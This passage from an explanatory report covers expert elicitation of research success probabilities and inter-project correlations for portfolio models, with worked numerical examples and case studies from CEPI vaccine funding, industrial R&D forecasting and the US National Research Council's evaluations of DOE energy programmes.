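# Expert elicitation of research success probabilities and correlations for portfolio models

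## What a portfolio model needs from experts

Expert elicitation is structured questioning that turns an expert's judgment into probabilities. Decision analysts developed the methods in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for decisions about extreme events. One early study dealt with seeding hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Researchers have since used elicitation with specialists in climate, food safety and medicine, and to estimate the future cost of solar panels, biofuels and nuclear plants. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues) reviews these energy studies.

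Governments and companies want estimates of research success partly because they have research budgets to divide among projects. A portfolio model calculates how to divide a budget based on how likely each project is to succeed, what a success would be worth, and whether the projects tend to succeed or fail together. Usually nobody has data on all of this, so modelers have to ask experts.

### Two grants, three projects

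Suppose a funder has $2 million and three candidate projects, A, B and C, which cost $1 million each. A project's success probability is the chance that it reaches a stated result by a stated date with a stated budget. Say it is 40% for A and B and 30% for C. The payoff, or value of a success, is $10 million.

For a single project, this is nearly all the funder needs. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (Lo, 2021) defines the expected value of a drug programme as the profits from an approved drug, times the probability of success, minus the costs. By that formula, A and B are worth $3 million each and C is worth $2 million, so the funder chooses A and B.

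But the ranking assumes that a second success is worth as much as the first. If all three projects are routes to the same vaccine, a second working vaccine may add very little. The value of a pair then depends mostly on the chance that at least one project works, which is 64% for A and B if they are independent, and 58% for A and C.

Now suppose A and B depend on the same untested assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each project works with probability 80%; if it is false, neither works. Each project still has a 40% chance of working, so an expert who assessed them one at a time would not notice the dependence. But the chance that at least one works is now 48%, and the funder should replace B with C, even though C is the least likely to succeed.

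| Expected payoff, before costs | Fund A and B | Fund A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Every success pays, all projects independent | $8.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Only the first success pays, all projects independent | $6.4 million | $5.8 million |
| Only the first success pays, A and B share an assumption | $4.8 million | $5.8 million |

Dependence is any tendency of projects to succeed or fail together, or of one to succeed when another fails. The usual measure is the correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that is zero for independent projects. For two projects with the same success probability p, it equals the chance that both succeed, minus p², all divided by p(1-p). A and B succeed together 32% of the time, so with p = 0.4 their correlation is (0.32 - 0.16)/0.24, or about 0.67. In this example, the funder should prefer C to B if the correlation between A and B exceeds 0.25.

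Correlation also governs risk. A project that pays V with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has an expected payoff of pV and a variance (the average squared distance from that expectation) of V²p(1-p). For two such projects with correlation r, the expected total is 2pV and the variance of the total is

2V²p(1-p)(1+r).

The expected total does not depend on r, so a funder whose payoffs simply add up and who does not mind risk can ignore dependence, but few funders are in that position. With V at $10 million and p at 40%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the total is $6.9 million if the projects are independent and $8.9 million if their correlation is 0.67. It falls to $4 million at -0.67, the lowest correlation possible with these odds, where the two projects never both succeed.

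### Ten projects with a 30% chance each

The effect grows with the number of projects. If ten independent projects each have a 30% chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, about 3%, so at least one succeeds with probability about 97%.

Now suppose all ten projects depend on a shared condition, called a common cause, that holds half the time. When it holds, each project has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others. When it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 30% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still three, but the correlation between any two projects is about 0.43. The chance that at least one succeeds is only 50%, because all ten fail whenever the condition does not hold.

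Lo gives a larger example, in which a fund backs 150 cancer drug programmes at $200 million each. Each programme has a 5% chance of success, and the fund can repay its lenders if at least three succeed. The chance of repayment is 98.18% if the programmes are independent, but it falls to 89.3% if the pairwise correlation is 10%, to 56.1% at 40% and to 22.9% at 80%. The expected number of successes is 7.5 in every case. Lo thinks near-independence is a fair approximation for rare diseases, which have little biology in common, but a poor one for a portfolio concentrated in a single class of cancer therapy.

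Even with each project's success probability, a correlation for every pair doesn't determine the chance of at least one success. Suppose there is a 43% chance that the ten projects all succeed or all fail together, and otherwise they are independent. The success probabilities and pairwise correlations are the same as in the common-cause example, but the chance of at least one success is 68% instead of 50%. So it matters whether an expert can explain why projects would fail together, as well as how strongly their outcomes are correlated.

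Records rarely help in estimating correlations. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, a chapter on dependence, notes that data on how quantities move together may be missing even where data on each quantity alone exist. Modellers often assume the correlations instead. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, a model of a fund for treatments of ALS (a fatal nerve disease), assigns correlations according to whether two treatments share a trial platform, a disease or a development method. Its share of strongly correlated pairs draws on one real trial, in which 2 of 21 pairs looked closely related.

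*Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes how the inputs to a vaccine funder's model were collected under a deadline. In 2018, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) had $140 million to spend and had to choose among 16 projects that together cost $390 million. To estimate the success probabilities, four or five reviewers from a pool of 27 judged each project on seven factors, such as team competence, safety and manufacturing speed. They gave a worst, a most likely and a best figure for each factor, and the model multiplied the seven together. Seven factors at 80% each give only 21%, so low overall probabilities were to be expected. To value the payoffs, 48 people chose between hypothetical portfolios. They put a high value on raising the chance of at least one working RNA vaccine technology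 from zero to 30%, but only about a quarter as much on raising it from 30% to 60%.

Nobody asked the experts how the projects' outcomes depended on each other. The model computes the chance that at least one project of a given type succeeds as if the projects were independent. Three of the four RNA projects used messenger RNA, so a flaw in that approach could have caused several to fail together. The formula would then overstate how much a second project of the same type adds, and the recommended portfolio held two projects each based on RNA, viral vectors and proteins. Even without this problem, the result was fragile, because the best portfolio had only a 54% chance of beating the runner-up.

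### When to ask, and when to count

When many similar cases exist, counting how often they succeeded is better than asking an expert. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* treats a subjective probability as a statement of one person's belief that should converge to the observed frequency, given plenty of evidence on identical repeated events. Drug development comes close to having such evidence. Lo's group at MIT estimates success rates by disease and phase of testing from hundreds of thousands of clinical trial events over two decades. Cancer drugs in trials have succeeded less than 5% of the time, so a scientist who gives a new one a 40% chance should have a very good explanation.

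But research projects are often new in the respect that matters, so a count of past projects covers the wrong cases. In energy, according to Verdolini and colleagues, experts know unpublished results, can judge technologies with hardly any history of use, and can say what a larger budget would change. They also need not assume that the past trend continues. The cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, for example, began to fall much faster after 1985, so a forecast from the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic. Even in medicine, records are lacking for very rare diseases and new mechanisms, and *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) names these as the cases for structured elicitation.

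However, experts can't always supply a sound probability when frequency data are missing. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it, and that their ability to predict is more doubtful the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Elicitation is also not a substitute for research. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe its results as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, good enough to act on until better evidence arrives.

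### How judgments go wrong

One project's failure doesn't show whether a 30% chance of success was a good estimate, but a long run of such estimates can be tested. An expert is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration alone is not enough. *The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies*, an earlier version of the review by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

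Overconfidence, the most common failure of calibration, means giving ranges that contain the true value less often than stated. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports studies in which as few as 65% of 95% ranges contained the true value. In a 1976 experiment, about 68% of the true values fell outside the ranges, whatever level of certainty the experimenter had asked for. O'Hagan cautions that researchers may pick quantities for such tests because their values are surprising, which would make people look more overconfident than they are. The usual countermeasures are to ask for the extremes of the range first and to give people practice with feedback. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people can build through repetition.

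Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. O'Hagan asked people on training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. An interviewer can reduce anchoring by not suggesting any numbers and by asking for the best estimate last.

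Availability bias means judging an event more probable because examples come easily to mind. For researchers, these will be recent results and results from their own laboratories. The remedy is to give the experts a dossier of all the relevant evidence, to read before the elicitation and keep in front of them during it.

Insensitivity to scale means giving much the same answer when a quantity changes enough that the answer should change too. In a budget model, an expert who gave a project the same chance of success with $10 million as with $50 million would be a concern. O'Hagan found something similar, though with degrees of certainty rather than research budgets. He asked people for an upper limit on the length of a taxi ride to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Their answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost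 sure" of. The standard defence is to ask the same expert about several budgets or dates, so that the answers have to be consistent with each other.

Motivational bias is the distortion of a judgment by the expert's interest in the result. It is a danger here because the people who know a project best are often those whose salaries depend on it. It does not always raise estimates. O'Hagan notes that experts may narrow their ranges to look expert, or widen them when they fear the consequences of a mistake. Organisers can record conflicts of interest, keep individual answers anonymous and recruit people with different stakes. Verdolini and colleagues report that the estimates of academics, companies and public bodies differ systematically for some energy technologies. Motivational bias could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that these groups have seen different evidence.

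### The steps of an elicitation

Most protocols follow a similar order. In Burgman (2026), for example, the organisers identify the experts, draft the questions, show the experts how well calibrated they are, settle what the questions mean, collect first estimates and then hold a discussion. There is little evidence for choosing one variant over another. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that almost every choice of method lacks empirical support, and O'Hagan knows of no proper trial that assigned real experts at random to different protocols.

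The first step is to define the event precisely enough to pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, meaning that once the date has come, everyone can agree on whether the event happened. "A much better battery" fails the test. "A battery pack that costs less than $60 per kilowatt-hour to make by the end of 2032, with public research funding of $50 million a year" comes much closer. The funding clause is easy to forget. Of the energy studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 21 specified a research budget and five did not. Experts in those five studies had to imagine the future budgets and average over them, so their answers are little use for setting the budget.

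O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts for a group that will meet, and advises against inviting anyone who will simply defer to another member. Energy studies have used between 3 and 163 experts. Adding more experts helps little, because specialists in a new technology have mostly read the same papers and tend to make the same errors. By some estimates, the benefit of each additional expert shrinks after the third or fourth. Morgan advises choosing experts to cover every major school of thought in the field, rather than to sample opinion as a poll does.

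Experts need training, and sending them instructions may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first ran an elicitation by correspondence, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them. An organiser can catch this early by watching experts work through a practice question with a known answer.

Questions come in two forms. The interviewer can name a value and ask for a probability, such as the chance that the cost will be below $60, or name a probability and ask for the matching value, called a percentile. The expert thinks the true cost has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th, the median. A set of percentiles also gives a success probability, because one can read off the chance of beating any target. Experts tend to give percentiles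 that are too close together, while naming a value anchors their answers to it. Asking both ways exposes contradictions but takes longer, and only 18% of the energy studies did it.

O'Hagan prefers to ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values first, then the median, then the quartiles, which with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. People seem to be better at judging whether ranges are equally likely than at giving a range they are 95% sure of.

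A good interviewer questions an expert's first answer. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport and says the drive could take 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight after a 60-minute drive. When asked whether it could take even longer in normal traffic, the colleague raises the maximum to perhaps 65 minutes. In his own studies, Morgan brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation at stake, to point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work, but more often the expert knows it and distrusts it for a reason worth recording.

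After this the experts see one another's answers and may revise them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a common version in which each person estimates alone and gives written reasons, the group discusses the points of greatest disagreement, and everyone estimates again. At CEPI the success probabilities fell significantly after the reviewers met in person, enough to change the ranking of the projects. The later figures were not necessarily better, since a group can also converge on a shared mistake or follow its most forceful member.

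The experts still give several answers, and the model needs one. Pooling combines them, most simply by averaging the probabilities, so three experts who say 10%, 20% and 60% give a pooled figure of 30%. Simple averages perform well and are robust, though some analysts give more weight to experts who have done better on questions with known answers. O'Hagan prefers to have the group agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, arguing that an average is nobody's actual opinion.

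Morgan would generally not combine experts' judgments, and certainly not when the result feeds a non-linear model, one whose output does not change in proportion to its inputs. The probability of at least one success is such an output. Suppose one expert gives each of ten independent projects a 10% chance of success and another gives each of them 50%. The probability that at least one project succeeds is 65% on the first expert's figures and 99.9% on the second's, which average to about 83%. Averaging the inputs first, to 30% per project, gives 97%. The results differ because averaging the inputs ignores a dependence between the projects. If nobody knows which expert is right, that uncertainty affects all ten at once.

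## Success probabilities given by industrial research managers

By 1964, management researchers had proposed more than eighty methods for choosing among industrial research and development (R&D) projects, but companies hardly used them. In *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, Meadows and Marquis (1968) of MIT thought this was mainly because none of the methods dealt properly with errors in the forecasts. They measured these errors by comparing companies' project forecasts with the actual results.

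### Forecasts from five laboratories

The data covered 144 completed projects from five commercial laboratories. Three belonged to chemical companies and one to an instrument maker that worked for NASA and the Defense Department. The fifth belonged to an equipment manufacturer that Mansfield and Brandenburg had studied two years earlier. The forecasts came from forms that staff filled in when each project was first funded. The project's leader later said whether it had succeeded technically, by producing the intended product, and commercially, by producing sales.

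Only the equipment manufacturer and one of the chemical laboratories had asked their staff for success probabilities. Their managers assumed that these probabilities were well calibrated. To check this at the chemical laboratory, Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects by stated probability and calculated, for each group, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true success rate. If the forecasts were accurate, about half of these ranges should have included the stated probability. They concluded that neither the technical nor the commercial probabilities were useful for distinguishing the more successful projects from the less successful ones. Mansfield and Brandenburg had found that projects with higher probabilities tended to do better at the equipment manufacturer, but the relationship was too weak for accurate prediction.

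This evidence is weak because the check on commercial probabilities used only 20 projects, and the sample left out every project that managers had turned down. If managers had already rejected the projects with poor chances, even a good forecaster would have had trouble predicting which of the rest would succeed.

The cost forecasts were poor too. In the chemical laboratory with the better estimates of total cost, those estimates explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs. In another laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimates. Cost errors also affect success probabilities, since a probability estimated for a $1 million budget is little help in judging a project that will need $2.4 million.

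More than half of the development money went to projects that never became commercial successes. Meadows and Marquis blamed forecasting errors, and argued that a company without such errors could halve its development spending and still produce as many new products. But a company can spend heavily on failures even when its forecasts are accurate. If every project has a 40% chance of success and the managers know it, 60% of the projects will still fail, and the managers could save the money spent on those projects only if they knew in advance which ones would fail.

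### Who gives the number

Part of the error seemed to depend on how a company organised its research. After one chemical company moved control of most development decisions from a committee of senior staff to teams of technical, production and marketing people, its laboratory staff's cost forecasts became significantly more accurate.

Rubenstein and Schröder (1977), in *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, examined why managers give different probabilities. They divided the assessment into four phases: perception, evaluation, transformation and review. Roughly, a manager takes in information about the project, weighs it, turns the judgment into a number and then reconsiders the number. Personal, organisational and situational factors can affect the assessment. Among these, the manager's relation to the project and rank in the organisation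 helped to explain the differences.

If a portfolio model takes each probability from whoever is closest to the project, differences between the probabilities may partly reflect differences between the assessors. However, insiders may have better evidence as well as a motive to exaggerate, so a company would need to check how their past projects turned out before discounting their probabilities.

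Exaggeration is a concern in industry. IRI's *Metric 41 Probability of Success*, guidance from an association for industrial research, warns that people may use the success probability to push favourite projects through. The guidance also recommends the measure, partly because a company that tracks its probabilities over time can learn how accurate its predictions are.

Experts may also disagree because they have different projects in mind. *Decision Analysis and Strategic Management of Research and Development* (Thomas, 1985) describes an electronics company where four senior engineers appraised ten possible project areas. They gave probability distributions for quantities such as costs and sales, and a simulation turned these into estimates of profit. The estimates for the same project often differed markedly, and the engineers had made different assumptions about what the project would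 be. Averaging their answers would have hidden these different assumptions. The company decided that in future the team should debate its assumptions before agreeing on the probabilities.

### Sandoz

A much more favourable account came from the Swiss drug maker Sandoz. In *Calling the shots in R&D*, a Harvard Business Review article, Balthasar, Boschi and Menke (1978) reported that subjective probabilities gave reliable estimates of potential success five to ten years in advance. That is a long time even in the drug industry, where Thomas puts the path from first formulation to sale at ten to twelve years.

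However, a company can forecast how many of its projects will succeed without knowing which ones, just as a weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day can be right about how many days will be wet.

### 559 inventions

The most detailed record comes from a Canadian programme that advised inventors on whether to continue with their ideas. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared the programme's grades for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 with the ideas' outcomes. The programme's analysts, mostly engineers, rated each idea on 37 attributes, such as technical feasibility, expected profitability and the strength of existing competition. After five to seven hours of work and a group meeting, they settled on an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop), without using a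 formula to combine the ratings.

Åstebro and Koehler then surveyed the inventors by telephone to find out whether they had ever started selling their inventions. Of the 559 ideas, 60 (11%) had reached the market, including 71% of those graded A and 1% of those graded E. If one picks a sold idea and an unsold idea at random, the sold one has the better grade 81% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the grades were assigned at random. Among the ideas that reached the market, the median return also fell with the grade, from 26% for A and B to -13% for C and -29% for D.

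The grades may have caused the outcomes, because an inventor who received an E might give up. Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that found this effect was small and that inventors' efforts mostly followed the quality of their ideas.

Calibration was harder to measure because the analysts had never given probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler counted grades of A, B and C as predictions of success. They then fitted a statistical model that used the attribute ratings to estimate how likely the analysts were to give an idea one of these grades, and treated that estimate as the analysts' probability that the idea would sell. By this measure the analysts were badly calibrated, with probabilities that were too high overall and too close to zero or one.

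Åstebro and Koehler's explanation is that the analysts neglected the base rate, which is how often ideas of this kind succeed. The analysts had a library of thousands of past reviews, but they used it to find a few similar ideas for comparison, not to count how many had reached the market. They also adjusted too little for uncertainty when they marked down ideas with unpredictable demand or risky development. Only about 4% of those ideas sold, compared with 15% of the others.

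The evidence that the probabilities were too high is weaker than it looks. The model's probabilities average 26% because Åstebro and Koehler counted grades of A, B and C as predictions of success, and the analysts gave those grades to 148 of the 559 ideas. But a C meant that an idea was worth pursuing with only modest returns. If only A and B had counted, the average would have been 12%, almost exactly the share of ideas that sold. Before the programme received any data on the base rate, its senior analyst said that the programme expected less than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially. This was close to the actual share, so the programme may have known the base rate roughly without building it into the grades.

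The ranking also got worse in a second sample of 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001. The analysts had become more cautious and gave a D to 383 of the ideas, including 26 of the 40 that sold. The ranking score for these years works out at only about 60%. Åstebro and Koehler describe the later forecasts as still accurate because 81% of them were correct, but predicting that no idea would sell would have been correct 91% of the time.

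### What ranking and calibration are each good for

Ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities, so an expert can inflate them all without changing the ranking. The table shows two invented sets of probabilities for the 559 ideas. In the first, an optimist inflates the probabilities but keeps the order of the grades, and in the second, a forecaster gives every idea the base rate.

| Grade | Ideas | Share sold | Optimist | Base rate only |
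|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 90% | 11% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 60% | 11% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 10% | 11% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Total sales (actual or predicted) | | 60 | 116 | 60 |
| Ranking score | | 81% | 81% | 50% |

The optimist ranks the ideas as well as the grades do but predicts nearly twice as many sales as there were. The base-rate forecaster predicts the total correctly but can't distinguish the ideas that will sell from those that won't.

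Good ranking is enough when a company has a fixed budget and every project has the same cost and the same payoff if it succeeds. Suppose each idea costs $1 million to back and each sale is worth $3 million. With $28 million to spend, the company should back the 28 ideas with an A, which bring in $60 million. The optimist's probabilities lead to the same choice.

Inaccurate probabilities can lead to losses when the company also has to decide how much to spend. In this example, an idea is worth backing if its chance of selling is more than one in three, and only the A ideas meet this test. On the optimist's figures, B and C meet it too, so the company would back 148 ideas and expect to gain about $94 million. In fact 45 of them would sell, and it would lose $13 million. The base-rate forecaster would also cost the company money, because it would be advised to back nothing and would miss the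 gain from the A ideas.

Calibration also matters when payoffs differ. If an A idea would pay $4 million and a B idea $10 million, the A idea has the higher expected payoff, $2.8 million against $2.4 million. The optimist also rates A as more likely to succeed, but would choose B because the optimist's probabilities give expected payoffs of $3.6 million for A and $6 million for B.

The same is true when the company mainly needs one success. If C ideas succeed or fail independently, the company needs eleven for a 90% chance that at least one sells. The optimist would stop at five, which actually give a 67% chance.

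One can also judge forecasts by the budgets they lead to. *Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection* applied four portfolio models to planning data from 30 real projects. It compared the resulting budgets with what managers had spent and with the best allocation in hindsight, and concluded that such models could be effective decision aids when used appropriately.

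If experts rank projects well but are poorly calibrated, Åstebro and Koehler suggest keeping their grades and looking up how often past projects with the same grade succeeded. In a rough test on their second sample of 465 later ideas, the success rates for each grade from 1989 to 1993 predict about 33 sales, and there were 40. That is a decent forecast of the total, even though the grades had become much worse at identifying which ideas would sell. Meadows and Marquis had proposed the same kind of correction for costs. In the laboratory where a quarter of projects cost more than 2.4 times the estimate, a manager who receives an estimate of $10,000 should allow a 25% chance that the project will cost more than $24,000.

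### Why Sandoz might have done better

Practice on many similar projects can't be the whole explanation, because the Canadian programme evaluated more than 13,000 ideas between 1976 and 2000 and had the same senior analyst for most of that time.

Feedback is a more plausible explanation. The Canadian analysts learned what had become of their ideas mainly from newspaper articles they happened to find, and nobody showed them the base rate until 1997. A drug company sees what happens to its own projects. The final outcome takes a decade to learn, but failures in animal tests and early human trials show up much sooner.

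The endpoints in drug development are also clear, because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. At the MIT study's laboratories, by contrast, project leaders judged whether their own projects had succeeded. A clear endpoint only helps if the experts are asked to forecast it. Whether an invention ever sold is a clear endpoint, but the Canadian analysts graded each invention's overall prospects instead of forecasting whether it would sell.

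Drug companies also have a base rate to start from. Thomas gives the historical chance of technical success for a new compound as 10% to 20%, and about half of the technical successes also succeed commercially. A manager who gave every compound 15% would probably forecast the number of technical successes over ten years quite well, without knowing anything about the individual compounds. This could produce a record like the one Balthasar reported, and it would help a company set the size of its research budget but not decide how to divide the budget among compounds.

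Selective reporting may also have contributed. A company whose forecasts had gone wrong would have had little reason to describe them in the Harvard Business Review, whereas Åstebro and Koehler drew their first sample at random from the programme's clients. A company can also make its own forecasts come true. If it gives a project a 5% chance and therefore cancels it, the project counts as a correctly predicted failure. This effect could be much larger than in the Canadian programme, where inventors were free to ignore the advice. A convincing test would need every probability the company recorded and the reason each failed project ended.

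## The US National Research Council's panels on energy research programmes

A company choosing between research projects mainly needs to know whether each one will succeed, but a government also needs to know whether someone else would do the research without its money. This second question is central to the National Research Council's report on the US Department of Energy (DOE), *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007). The Council is part of the US National Academies and advises the federal government on science.

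Congress had first asked the Council to review the department's past research on fossil energy and energy efficiency. That study, published in 2001, found that the research had been worth more than it cost overall, although some programmes were expensive failures. Congress then paid for reviews of current programmes, to help decide which to continue, expand, scale back or end. The department's efficiency office already published forecasts of benefits, but the Council noted that these assumed the programmes would reach their goals. The Council tried out its own method in *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005). For the 2007 report it applied a refined version to six programmes: coal gasification, carbon sequestration, natural gas production, small-scale local power generation, hybrid vehicles and energy saving in the chemical industry.

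### How the panels worked

Each programme had its own panel, ideally of six to eight people. The recommended mix included a manufacturer, a user of the technology, an industrial research manager, a policy analyst, a specialist in the technology and an economist. Members could come from institutions that worked with the department, but could not be directly involved in the programme under review. One decision analyst helped all six panels so that they would apply the method consistently.

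Each panel met twice in late 2005, for two days each time. At the first meeting, programme staff presented their goals, budget and benefit estimates and answered questions. The panel then listed the main uncertainties in closed session. Under the standard procedure, the analyst sent each member a questionnaire before the second meeting to ask for probabilities, and at that meeting the members discussed their largest disagreements and estimated the probabilities again.

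The panels pooled their answers in different ways. The gasification panel agreed on its probabilities as a group. The chemicals panel's members made separate estimates and then reconciled the few that stood out. The sequestration panel averaged its members' answers and also published the individual cost estimates, which show how far the members disagreed.

Programme staff did not set the probabilities, which reduced the risk of motivational bias. But they still influenced the results by supplying much of the information and some of the payoffs. The chemicals panel, for example, multiplied its own probabilities by energy savings that the department's contractor had estimated. It also suggested that staff state their own view of each project's risks in future. One drawback of the outsiders' independence was that the sequestration panel did not receive detailed material on individual projects,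 and its members thought they could have given somewhat better estimates with it.

### The decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and uncertain events, with a probability on each branch that leads from an event. In the Council's version, the first fork is the government's choice whether to fund the programme. The next is the technical result, and the last is how far the market adopts the technology, which depends on competing technologies, regulation and whatever else the technology needs to be useful. The analyst multiplies the benefit at the end of each path by the probabilities along it, then adds up the results separately for funding and no funding. The programme's expected benefit is the total with funding minus the total without it.

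The tree has several levels of technical success because the department often set ambitious goals. Several panels thought that a programme had very little chance of meeting its goals on schedule, but a programme that falls short or finishes late can still be valuable.

The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation*, an appendix to the 2007 report, explains the arithmetic with invented numbers for research on efficient lighting.

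| Best result by US industry | Chance with funding | Chance without funding |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lumens per watt | 10% | 0% |
| 100 lumens per watt | 50% | 30% |
| No advance | 40% | 70% |
| Expected benefit to the US | $3,136 million | $2,323 million |

The programme is therefore worth $813 million. Crediting it with the full $3,136 million benefit would overstate its value almost fourfold, because most of that benefit would occur without the programme.

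The example also includes research abroad. With funding, US industry has a 10% chance of reaching 150 lumens per watt and other countries have a 50% chance of reaching 100. The tree multiplies these to get a 5% chance of both, which assumes that the two results are independent. Laboratories working with similar materials would probably meet some of the same obstacles, so an analyst with a real programme should ask for the probability of the second result given the first.

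### Carbon sequestration

The carbon sequestration programme aimed to capture carbon dioxide from coal power plants and store it underground, while adding no more than 10% to the cost of electricity by 2012. The programme would cost $875 million through 2020. The panel thought power companies would never adopt the technology unless the government limited emissions, so it assumed a tax of $100 per ton of carbon from 2012, then repeated the exercise with a tax of $300.

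The main technical uncertainty was how much capture and storage would add to the cost of electricity. The panel members gave probabilities that the added cost in 2012 would be 0-10%, 10-20%, 20-30% or more than 30%. They then gave probabilities for 2017 conditional on the 2012 result, and for 2022 conditional on both earlier results. In principle this required 84 probabilities for each tax level with funding and another 84 without it. They could skip many of these, for example because they saw no chance that the added cost would rise between 2012 and 2017.

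To calculate averages, the panel used 5%, 15%, 25% and 40% to represent the four ranges. A member who assigned a probability of 0.4 to the 20-30% range and 0.6 to the highest range would expect an added cost of 34%. The members' actual expectations for 2012, without the programme and with the lower tax, ranged from 32% to 39%.

The second uncertainty was whether regulators and the public would allow large-scale storage. The table compares the panel's average judgments for the $100 tax with the assumptions in the department's benefit calculation.

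| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost in 2017, panel | 24% | 28% |
| Added cost in 2017, department | 10% | 57% |
| Chance of permission for large-scale storage, panel | 77% | 66% |

The panel expected the programme to lower the added cost in 2017 by 4 percentage points, whereas the department assumed 47 points. The panel thought the department was very optimistic about its own research and quite pessimistic about everyone else's.

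For each path through the tree, the panel estimated how many plants power companies would build and how much cheaper the plants' electricity would be than the best alternative. If storage was allowed and the added cost was only 5% from 2012 onward, the technology would be worth about $36 billion. If the added cost never fell below 20%, nobody would build the plants and the benefit would be zero. The panel averaged these values, weighted by its probabilities, and multiplied the result by the chance that storage would be allowed. The total was $3.5 billion higher with the programme than without it, which is about four times what the programme cost.

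Part of this benefit came from public acceptance rather than better technology. If permitted storage were worth $10 billion whether or not the department did any research, raising the chance of permission from 66% to 77% would be worth $1.1 billion by itself. The members disagreed a fair amount about these probabilities, and the panel noted that the federal government had a poor record of persuading the public that such projects were safe. The panel should therefore have given more justification for the 11-point improvement.

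The $3.5 billion is also conditional on the tax. The *Guidance* discourages panels from assigning probabilities to its economic scenarios, so that policymakers can concentrate on the ones they find likely or important. But someone dividing a budget has to weigh the scenarios. If the programme is worth $3.5 billion with the tax and nothing without it, the expected benefit covers the cost only if the tax has at least roughly a 25% chance. The United States did not introduce a carbon tax in 2012.

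### Why the estimate fell from $35 billion

The 2005 panel had valued the same programme at $35 billion, ten times as much. According to the National Research Council, the two panels forecast similar costs with the department's support and differed mainly about what would happen without it.

The 2005 panel adopted the department's forecast, in which costs fell only modestly without the programme. The 2007 panel expected companies to do much of the research themselves once they knew a tax was coming, so the programme would bring the results forward by only about three years. The 2005 panel also assumed that power companies would build a fixed amount of sequestration capacity at any price. The 2007 analysis let them choose nuclear, wind or gas plants instead when these were cheaper.

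An error in a success probability could hardly have had such a large effect. If an expert says 40%, the correct figure can be at most two and a half times as high, but a funder can overstate its own contribution by any factor. If a project has a 40% chance of success with a grant and a 38% chance without it, the grant adds only 2 percentage points. An expert who gives only the 40% figure leaves out most of what the funder needs to know.

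### The chemicals panel

The chemicals panel assessed 22 small projects with a combined budget of $7 million a year. Its members rated each project separately, with chances of technical success between 5% and 50% and chances of market success between 10% and 70%. Combining the two gave an average success probability of 7.5%, which implies between one and two successes in the whole programme. The panel called this consistent with past research. However, the department had cited studies of similar projects with a success rate of 16%, which would imply three or four successes.

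The members also estimated the benefits of each of the programme's three parts directly. For the two smaller parts, with four and five projects, these estimates were within 15% of the totals from the project ratings. For the largest part, with 13 projects, the direct estimate was ten times the total from the ratings. The National Research Council blamed this partly on the questionnaire, which did not offer very low benefits as an answer, and partly on the difficulty of adding up the benefits of many unrelated projects in one's head. The panel concluded that rating projects individually was more reliable for such a varied collection. However, the comparison can't show which total was more accurate, and the faulty questionnaire may explain much of the gap.

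The panel simulated the programme many times, using the project probabilities, to find the range of possible benefits. It described the projects as diverse and unrelated and mentioned no correlations between them. Their chemistry may have been unrelated, but the projects shared a market. The panel expected companies to build few, if any, large new plants for basic chemicals in the United States, because energy prices had risen and production was moving abroad. The projects also depended on the same budget, which had fallen from $13 million to $7 million in three years.

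Common causes like these make it more likely that all the projects will fail. If each of the 22 projects has a 7.5% chance of success and they are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 82%. With the same 7.5% chance each, that probability falls to 49% if they all need a healthy domestic industry that has a 50% chance of existing.

### Six evaluations, but no portfolio

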